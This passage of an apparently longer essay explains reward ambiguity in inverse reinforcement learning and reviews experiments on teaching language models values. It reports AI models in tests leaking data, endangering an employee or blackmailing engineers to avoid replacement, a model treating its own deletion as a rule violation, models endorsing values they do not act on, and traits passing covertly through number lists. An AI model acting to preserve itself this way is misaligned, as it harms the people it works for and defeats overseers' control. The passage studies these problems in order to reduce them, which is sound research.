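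Some differences between reward functions don't affect the gardener's choices, however the builder changes the paths. Suppose there is a bench halfway along the left path, and one reward function adds 4 points for arriving at it and subtracts 4 for leaving. Every trip past the bench gains 4 points and then loses them, so as long as all trips end at the shed, her choices can't reveal whether the bonus is there. A reader who looked only at the bonus might wrongly conclude that she loves the bench.

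Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of change in 1999 and named it *potential shaping*. It gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is 0 where the task ends. The reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in $s'$ then changes to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, describes how patient the agent is. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. The potentials along any trip cancel, except for the one at the start. The total reward for every route from the gate therefore changes by $-\Phi(\text{gate})$, so the best route stays the best. In the example, the bench has a potential of 4, everything else has a potential of 0, and $\gamma$ is 1.

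### What a demonstrator's lapses reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found a formula for all the reward functions that could lie behind the choices of an *entropy-regularised* agent. This agent gets a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping its choices varied. As a result, it takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the gardener chooses between whole routes worth −3 and −5, she goes left with probability

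$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-5}} \approx 0.88$$

With a reward of −10 for crossing flowers and nothing for steps, she would go right only about once in 22,000 trips. The engineer can therefore infer from her lapses how much better the left path is for her, which would be impossible if she always chose the better path. But a reward of −2 for crossing flowers would also make her go left 88% of the time. The engineer can infer that the left path is 2 points better, but not whether the difference comes from steps or flowers.

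When actions also have later consequences, the formula is

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $f$ is the reward, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the observed probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. The value $v(s)$ is everything the agent can expect to gain from $s$ onwards. Cao and colleagues proved that any choice of numbers for $v$ gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour. Counting the unknowns helps to explain this. With 20 situations and 5 actions, a reward function has 100 entries. The observed probabilities supply only 80 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The 20 values of $v$ make up the difference.

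Choices depend on both the immediate reward of an action and the rewards that follow. Suppose turning left yields $x$ points now and $y$ points one step later, while turning right yields nothing. The choices of a gardener with discount factor $\gamma$ reveal only $x + \gamma y$. If this total is 6 for a gardener with $\gamma = 0.5$, turning left could yield 6 points now and nothing later, or 1 point now and 10 later. Suppose a second gardener has the same reward function but is more patient, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and her choices reveal a total of 8. The difference of 2 must equal $0.4y$, so $y$ is 5 and $x$ is 3.5.

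Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors, or in different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant, provided that the two settings differ enough. The exact condition is that certain linear equations connecting the settings have only trivial solutions. If the settings only just meet this condition, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The method can also reveal that two agents don't share a reward function, because there may be no single reward function that fits them both.

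The theorem requires the engineer to know $\lambda$ and both discount factors. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. If the reward can also depend on the situation that follows, the engineer again cannot detect the bench bonus in any garden, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### When ambiguity is harmless

An engineer may not need to find the one true reward function. Skalse and colleagues give a precise test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ be whatever the engineer wants to compute from it, such as the best route. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

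$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Any two reward functions that the data can't separate must lead to the same answer. The bench bonus passes this test for choosing routes to the shed, but fails it for deciding whether to give the gardener a bench for her birthday.

They then worked out what several kinds of data leave open, even in unlimited amounts.

| Data | What remains open |
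|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Exact probabilities of a noisily rational agent's actions | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for events that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes more |

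Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because, as with the gardener's lapses, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how strongly someone prefers one option to another, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of preferences. They can show that someone prefers a rose to a daisy and a daisy to nothing, but not whether she prefers a guaranteed daisy to an even chance of a rose.

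Most of this ambiguity is harmless for finding the best policy in the same environment, but it can matter in a new one. Suppose the gardener pushes a wheelbarrow along a slippery path, and each push has an even chance of keeping it on the path or sliding it into the flowers. Her choices show that a push is worth −5 on average. This could mean 0 for staying on the path and −10 for the flowers, or −10 for staying on the path and 0 for the flowers. On a drier path, where only one push in ten slides, the average would be −1 under the first reward function and −9 under the second. Other pairs of numbers that average −5 on the slippery path could give any average on the drier one. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for rewards that may depend on an action's outcome. This is one reason to want demonstrations from varied environments, which also improved transfer in simulations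 by Villin and colleagues.

Their test sorts cases into harmless and harmful but doesn't show how much harm to expect. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring each choice's loss under every reward function that fits the demonstrations, then making the choice whose worst loss is smallest. In the garden with the 7-step left path, suppose the only candidates are −1 per step and −10 for crossing flowers. Going left loses 2 points under the first and nothing under the second, while going right loses nothing under the first and 10 points under the second. The robot should therefore go left, which loses at most 2 points.

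The result depends on the scale of the candidate rewards. A reward of −1 for crossing flowers explains the original trips just as well as −10, but replacing −10 with −1 would make the worst losses 2 for left and 1 for right, so the robot should go right. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by fixing the range of possible rewards in advance, but demonstrations of optimal choices don't determine that range. They also found that when the aim is to report a reward function rather than choose an action, the safest one to report may not itself fit the data, because it can lie in the middle of the candidates without being one of them.

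### Demonstrators who reason badly

The gardener has so far made only random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones, such as underestimating how long a job will take. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the person's errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so watching for longer can't help.

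Three hypothetical gardeners always choose the same paths. Ada dislikes walking and picks the path that best satisfies her preferences. Bea loves walking but picks the path that least satisfies hers. Cleo has no preferences and follows reflexes that happen to produce the same choices.

| Gardener | Reward | Left 3 steps, right 5 | Left 7 steps, right 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −1 per step | picks −3 over −5: left | picks −5 over −7: right |
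| Bea | +1 per step | picks 3 over 5: left | picks 5 over 7: right |
| Cleo | 0 | reflex: left | reflex: right |

Watching them in a new garden would not tell them apart. Bea has Ada's reward and planner, both with the sign reversed, and the two reversals cancel. This makes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem worse than the earlier ambiguity about steps and flowers, which changing the paths could reduce. Their differences matter to anyone who wants to help, because Ada would welcome a shortcut, Bea would want the longest route possible, and Cleo wouldn't care. If the observer assumes nothing about planners, every reward function is compatible with every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a robot then does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some compatible reward function.

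It is natural to reply that Bea and Cleo are far-fetched and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A program that describes a planner and a reward needs only one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
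2. A short instruction also turns the policy into someone like Cleo, who follows it whatever the reward is. Another turns it into a perfectly rational agent who gets 1 point for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. Reversing both signs gives that agent's opposite.
3. These three trivial pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Any realistic account of a person's values and biases also has an opposite, with both signs reversed, that is about equally simple.

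Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic account is more complicated than the trivial ones. A realistic account would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate someone's values from their errors. These are good reasons to believe the conjecture, but they don't prove it. If it is false, simplicity might count against Cleo, but it still wouldn't favour Ada over Bea, since "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest".

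The argument shows less about whether an observer can describe what the gardener *does*. All three accounts make the same predictions, so a courier who only wants to go where the gardener would go can use any of them. But the observer can't use behaviour alone to justify the claim that the gardener wants short walks.

### Adding assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they didn't learn from observation. (McDowell thought that people continue a series in the same way for a similar reason.)

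Engineers can build such assumptions into their methods. They usually assume that people are rational apart from random noise, which rules out both Bea and Cleo. But under this assumption, systematic errors can be mistaken for preferences. A gardener who misjudges the length of the same path every day will seem to like that path. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, including extreme impatience, while inferring people's preferences. Engineers can also watch people do tasks whose reward is already known, learn how they plan, and assume that they plan similarly elsewhere.

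*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from data in a separate step and ran into serious practical difficulties. It also reviews work by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. The second part of that finding is encouraging, since no model of a person will be exactly right.

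The engineer could also ask the gardener what she wants, but speech is behaviour too. If Bea is as perverse in conversation as she is on the path, she will say that she hates walking. The engineer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it doesn't follow from her trips.

Even with a correct model of someone's bias, their behaviour may not determine their reward precisely enough. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount *hyperbolically*, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $1/(1+t)$ as much as one now. Experiments suggest that this describes people better than the usual $\gamma^t$. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). She can also go home instead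 of buying the membership or instead of exercising. At the start, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ and going home is worth 0, so a naive planner buys the membership. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home without exercising.

But other rewards produce the same behaviour. Suppose she enjoys buying the membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−2) and gets only a small benefit from it (2). At the start, she plans to buy the membership and go home, which is worth 1. At the gym, exercising is worth $-2 + 2/2 = -1$. The scores that guide her choices are all the same as before, so even her lapses will look the same. Now suppose a friend wants to advise her using consistent discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. Exercising is worth $-16 + 27 = 11$ with the first set of rewards, so the friend should tell her to stay, but only $-2 + 1.8 = -0.2$ with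 the second, so the friend should tell her to go home.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly all environments whenever the two ways of discounting give different weight to the next step. The problem remains even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of how she discounts. If people want help with the plans they would make if they were not impatient, as many gym members presumably do, their behaviour alone may not show what help to give.

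In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful result for several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the engineer declares an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best, and only reward functions consistent with all the limits are kept. Suppose each step loses 1 point and crossing the flowers loses an unknown number of points, $c$. One helper takes a 5-step path over the flowers when a 3-step path around them is open, and the engineer is sure that this loses at most 6 points. Then $2 + c \le 6$, so $c$ is at most 4. Another helper takes a 7-step path around the flowers instead of the 5-step path over them, and the engineer is sure that this loses at most 1 point. Then $2 - c \le 1$, so $c$ is at least 1. Together, the two limits show that crossing the flowers is as bad as 1 to 4 steps, even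 if neither helper is an expert.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of surviving reward functions, and they give conditions under which the set converges to the rewards that would make the unseen expert's behaviour optimal. One of these conditions doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since declaring that a helper loses at most 6 points excludes someone like Bea. If a limit is too strict, the method may throw out the true reward. Some trivial candidates also survive, including a reward that gives every action in every situation the same number, so the engineer needs a further reason for choosing among the surviving rewards.

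### When no reward function fits

All these results concern cases where too many reward functions fit the behaviour, but sometimes none does. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a *Markov* reward can make a chosen set of policies better than all the others. A Markov reward, the standard format in reinforcement learning, depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier.

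Suppose the robot passes two forks on its way to the shed. Its owner wants it to go left at one fork and right at the other, so that neither side of the garden gets trampled twice. She doesn't mind which comes first. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for going left and right at the first fork, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the rewards at the second. The two acceptable policies earn $x_L + y_R$ and $x_R + y_L$. The unacceptable ones earn $x_L + y_L$ and $x_R + y_R$. But

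$$(x_L + y_R) + (x_R + y_L) = (x_L + y_L) + (x_R + y_R)$$

No choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then have to be larger than the right side, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues use the same pattern as one of their counterexamples. In another, a robot on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in it.

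Demonstrations can't get around this limit. If the owner demonstrates both acceptable trips equally often, she goes left half the time at each fork. A method that ignores the earlier fork can't distinguish this from having no preference. A robot that copies those frequencies will go the same way twice on half its trips. Yet the owner's rule can be stated in one sentence: "At the second fork, go the other way."

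The limit comes from what counts as a situation. If the robot remembers its first turn, then "at the second fork, having gone left" and "at the second fork, having gone right" are different situations, and the engineer can give a point for going right in the first and left in the second. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions such a construction, which resolves the counterexample. Using several reward functions at once also helps. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such combinations can pick out any set of policies that don't randomise, apart from degenerate cases. In the garden, the engineer could count left and right turns separately and require that neither total exceeds one.

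Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no matching reward. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one. They also provide an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a matching reward or shows that none exists. Finally, they show that a task can have a matching reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A reward function that expresses a value perfectly in one garden may therefore need replacing in another, even though the value hasn't changed.

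### Too many statements

If no Markov reward fits, the engineer can try another format, such as a reward that depends on past states and actions, or an ordinary sentence. If many rewards fit, she has many candidate statements of the value and needs a reason to choose one. Neither result shows that a value learned from demonstrations is impossible to state.

The engineer can easily find a reward function that fits a single policy by giving 1 point for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly rational agent has exactly this reward, and setting $v$ to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives a similar one for an agent whose choices vary. But such a reward is just the policy rewritten as a table of points, so it is no shorter and doesn't cover new forks. The theorems about identifiability don't show whether a better statement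 exists.

When several short statements fit the gardener's trips, the courier may be able to follow any of them in gardens where they agree. Where they disagree, an engineer who wants to describe the robot can build a garden in which they imply different routes and watch which one the robot takes. Studying the gardener's trips again is unlikely to settle the question, because two robots can match every trip and still differ at the next fork. Language models trained on identical data can likewise end up with different values. Each robot may therefore need its own description.

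## Training experiments: examples alone, and examples with reasons

When several values fit the same demonstrations, researchers can't predict from mathematics alone which one a learner will pick up, because that depends on how it generalises. They study this by varying the training material, then testing the learner on cases where the candidate values lead to different actions.

### Copying the wrong cue

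*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, describes a basic way imitation can go wrong. Suppose engineers record a driver with a camera that can also see a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for a few seconds at a time, so if the light is on in one frame, the driver is probably still braking in the next. A policy trained by behavioural cloning can therefore get most frames right by braking when the light is on, which is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. But once the policy controls the car, the light won't come on until the car brakes, so the car doesn't stop for the first pedestrian. If the engineers had covered the dashboard, the policy might have predicted the recordings slightly less well but driven much better.

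More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the light comes on with braking in all of them. De Haan and colleagues tested the problem in simulated control tasks and Atari games by letting the learner see the expert's previous action, and found that this could make the clones perform worse. To fix this, they trained a policy that could run on different subsets of the cues, then chose a subset by asking the expert questions or by trying the policy out. Both methods give the learner information that the original demonstrations lacked.

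Language models can make a similar mistake. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is vague. The team wrote examples in which the assistant did this, and each one was reasonable. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" So many requests in the data were vague that "always ask" fitted the examples about as well as "ask when the request is vague".

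The team then built a tool to catch such patterns before training. One language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring patterns, and another counts how often each appears. Using it, the team found that many of the example answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and suspected that this habit was making the model go along with users' delusions. After they removed those examples and retrained, the model's rate of validating openings fell from 26% to 20%, but it confirmed delusions about as often as before. The team had correctly described a real pattern in the demonstrations but was wrong about its effect on how the model responded to delusions.

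### Identical examples with different reasons

Engineers could also try telling the learner which cue matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, tested whether a written explanation can resolve ambiguity in a set of examples. Developers normally train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Li and colleagues added a stage between these two, called midtraining, in which the model trains on invented memos, reports and blog posts that discuss its constitution and the reasons behind it.

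They wrote two constitutions with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but based them on a liking for affordable things in one and a liking for American things in the other. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, each on documents about a different constitution. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences. In the garden example, this is like telling one robot that the gardener hates walking and another that she loves flowers, then showing both the same trips.

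The two models differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both models were fine-tuned on the same conversations, so nobody could have predicted this difference from those conversations alone. The mathematical results on reward ambiguity imply that such pairs of learners are possible, and the cheese experiment deliberately produced one.

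The examples mattered too, since models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended value less strongly. This is a little surprising, because the conversations fit both values equally well and so give no information about which one to adopt. A plausible explanation is that the documents describe an assistant that likes cream cheese *because* it is affordable, and once fine-tuning gives the model the liking for cream cheese, the rest of the description fits it better. This explanation also fits a result reported in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

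The cheese experiment supports McDowell's view that pupils' background determines how they generalize from a few cases. But in this experiment, engineers supplied the relevant background in written documents, so a learner can get at least some of the background it needs from text.

#### Temptations at the office

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The constitution for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were ordinary conversations, each with a single question and answer and no email or tools.

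| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither the documents alone nor the examples alone came close to the combination. That is clearly true of the older model, Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the difference is much smaller, 14% against 7%, and it disappeared when the team increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen3 trained only on examples with reasoning eventually reached almost zero, as did the model that had also trained on documents, which needed about a tenth as many of these examples for a similar result. The documents may therefore have reduced the number of examples needed to teach something that a large enough set of examples with reasoning could also teach on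 its own. Since both models ended up near zero, a harder test would be needed to find out whether that is so.

The office tests also used a different order of training from the cheese experiment. In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that they had given the documents to models that already knew how to act as assistants, to find out whether the method would help models in actual use.

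#### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

The same team compared three versions of a constitution, all containing the same five rules. One gave no further explanation, another explained the values behind each rule, and a third divided the rules into many subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Each model trained on the same amount of text and examples.

Both longer versions led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. The team also read the models' reasoning and found that models trained on bare rules sometimes used the rules as excuses. The Decoder describes a model that treated its own deletion as an irreversible action, a kind of action one of its rules was supposed to prevent. In Qwen2.5, such misuse appeared in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

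Ryle and McDowell would have expected a bare rule to go wrong in this way, because a rule doesn't specify how to apply it. But adding text helped in both cases, whether it gave reasons or more rules. This suggests that some of the judgement a short rule leaves to its reader can be written down in a longer statement. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than a general principle such as behaving like an ethical human. That principle has the same weakness as "Take the path a considerate person would take".

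### Examples that contradict the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a separate group (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these effects hold up. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit by picking the cheapest ship. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, and tested it on cases where they favoured different ones.

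With these ambiguous examples, the largest model followed the motive in its documents. It chose the charter's ship 90% of the time after charter documents and the cheapest ship 92% of the time after profit documents. This is the same pattern as the cheese result, from a different team and on a model of about 110 billion parameters. The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the assistant chose against the motive in the documents. The charter model then chose the charter's ship only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest ship 46% of the time.

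Baines and colleagues call the effect of the documents brittle. But a learner that weighs evidence sensibly should also change its mind quickly here. Suppose the documents make the charter motive 1,000 times as likely as the profit motive. The ambiguous examples leave this ratio alone, however many there are, because both motives predict them equally well. Suppose that when the motives conflict, a profit-seeker picks the cheapest ship nine times in ten and a charter-follower does so one time in ten. Each example of this kind then favours profit by nine to one, and after four of them the ratio is

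$$\frac{1000}{9^4} = \frac{1000}{6561} \approx 0.15$$

so profit is already more likely. The charter model saw 164 such examples and no conflicting example in which the assistant followed the charter. Someone who had read that the gardener loves flowers, and then watched her trample them on every occasion when sparing them cost her something, would also stop believing what they had read.

The result is still worrying for engineers, because nobody can guarantee that a large set of examples has no mistakes that all point the same way. The 2% also changed more than a single preference. The charter model had followed the charter no matter how much more the charter's ship cost, but it now did so less often as the price rose. In conversation, though, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so the few examples that changed its choices hardly affected its self-report.

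The documents also had less influence when the team replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for picking the right ship instead of showing it the answer. The team tested this on a different model, Gemma 4. The charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by 34% when it trained on examples, but by only 8% when it trained with reinforcement learning and wrote no reasoning. When it did write out its reasoning, it often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still picked the cheapest ship.

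Documents without matching examples can have very little effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on 230,000 invented texts about AI systems behaving well with one trained on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. Both models were then trained in mathematics and coding, but not in safe behaviour. They differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions that resembled the texts. On more realistic conversations they were mostly similar, and when acting as agents neither differed significantly, on average, from a model that had seen no such texts. These texts were about fictional AI systems, whereas Li and colleagues' documents were about the model's own constitution, and OpenAI gave no examples of the intended behaviour afterwards. The two results are therefore compatible, and both suggest that descriptions do little until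 examples connect them to the model's own behaviour.

Later training can also undo a value without contradicting it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) further trained two of Li and colleagues' finished models on ordinary requests unrelated to the constitution. At its worst point, the model trained on examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement on the office tests, while the model that had trained on documents first had lost 39%. They ran this only once for each model, so the exact figures may not hold, but the difference is large. An accurate description of a model's values may therefore need revising after training on something unrelated to them.

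### Reasons inside the examples

Reasons can also be written into the examples themselves, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did in *Teaching Claude Why*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, and wanted to stop it from blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios where it faced replacement. In three tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

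The team first collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. Fine-tuning on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%, even though the right action in the tests was almost the same as in the examples. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction to the assistant, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to be open about its doubts. They deleted this instruction before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant again resisted but discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on the best of these sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

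Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples that looked much less like the tests. In these, the user rather than the assistant faces a moral problem, such as a goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule, and the assistant only gives advice. Training on about three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the earlier examples, which had reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of automated tests.

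To make the advice, Claude drafted each user's problem and revised it, then wrote an answer and rewrote it with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in view. When the team skipped revising the problem, misbehaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answer, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The model trained on the advice behaved better without the constitution in front of it, because that written text had improved the examples it learned from.

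These results come from a developer testing its own models, mostly with its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other laboratories may not get the same effects. The comparison between 15% and 3% also has a weakness, because an instruction that makes an assistant discuss ethics may change its answers in other ways, for example by making them more careful or thorough. And reasons inside an example are still part of a demonstration, since the model learns to produce answers like those of an assistant that reasons aloud. So the experiment compares two kinds of demonstration, one of which shows more of how the demonstrator decides, but it doesn't compare showing a value with stating it.

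De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea on a much simpler behaviour. They trained a small model on mathematics problems whose final answers appeared in a box, hoping it would learn to box every answer. On other subjects, such as advice about gifts, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. The model had learned too narrow a rule, the reverse of Gemini's error with clarification. When each training answer began with a first-person statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate on other subjects rose to 94.5%. The rate stayed high when the training gave the model no credit for producing the box itself, so stating the policy was enough to produce the action.

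However, an irrelevant sentence also helped. When the answers began by saying the question was one of a larger set of problems, the model boxed 62.5% of its answers on other subjects. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 62.5%, so the statement about boxing clearly added something, but part of the improvement did not depend on what the sentence meant.

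They also tried to make a model show concern for animals. One set of training answers gave practical advice with reasons about animal suffering, and a comparison set gave the same advice with ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on the first set showed more concern in new conversations, including some where the user claimed that shrimp don't feel pain. It didn't bring up animals when asked about coding. In a similar test, they tried to make a model argue against being shut down and found the same pattern, although the comparison answers still contained some arguments for staying switched on.

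These results fit Julia Annas's view that a learner who only copies won't know what to do when the situation changes, and that reasons help. But they don't show why reasons help. A reason may give the model a better grasp of when the behaviour is appropriate, as Annas would say, or the model may have learned to write the reason as a sentence and then continue consistently with it. De la Fuente and Conmy favour the second explanation for boxing, because inserting the sentence at the start of an answer makes a box more likely.

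#### Reciting a document without adopting it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. The combination reduced blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%, although no training example resembled blackmail. They note that a model might learn to recite the constitution perfectly without acting on it. As evidence against this, they report that models with better recall also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often.

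That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models differed in how much they had trained on these documents. More training could improve both recall and behaviour without either causing the other. Other teams have found that models can state or endorse values without reliably acting on them. At Google DeepMind, early versions of Gemini could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, and the team spent weeks failing to get good results from documents. Baines and colleagues' charter model endorsed its charter but chose the cheapest ship. A good score on questions about a constitution is therefore poor evidence that a model has adopted it.

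### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments so far, a careful reader of the examples could at least have guessed at the value they might teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where this seems impossible, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
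2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training only on lists of numbers, the student sometimes outputs "cat" far more often than it did before. The lists are demonstrations in the usual sense, since they record what the teacher did in a situation and the student learns to do the same. But none of the 10,000 lists mentions cats, so someone who read them all would not see what else the student learns from them.

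Simon Schrodi and colleagues compared the teacher's numbers with those that a model without the instruction would have produced, and found that the effect depends on the few places where the two would differ. When they left those places out of the training, the effect vanished. So an analyst can locate the signal by using the models, even though nobody can find it by reading the numbers. The preference itself can be stated briefly and accurately, since the student likes cats and will say so, but an analyst has to learn this by questioning the student rather than by reading the training data.

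#### Whether the effect is an artefact

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect comes from a particular method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model. LoRA, a popular cheaper method, keeps each original table of weights $W_0$ fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the *rank* $r$ limits how complicated it can be. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With $r = 8$, the tables $B$ and $A$ contain 32,000 numbers each.

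They trained students at many ranks. The preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never passed. Very low and very high ranks weakened the effect, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a student with enough capacity can learn the teacher's number habits directly, while a more restricted student may more easily adopt the preference that goes along with those habits.

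The effect also depended on the short opening message that normally tells Qwen models they are Qwen. One group of students was trained with this message in place, on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. At rank 32, they named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test included the message, but only 12.9% when it didn't. The rate before training was 8.9%. In some experiments, switching off the correction at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. A preference that mostly disappears when an opening message is removed is closer to a habit than to a value.

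This is good evidence about the models Nief and colleagues studied, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies there. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested the effect with 30 favourite colours in a Qwen model and found that a student often moves towards the teacher's colour or a related one. That is compatible with Nief and colleagues' account, since a side effect of a training method can still follow a regular pattern.

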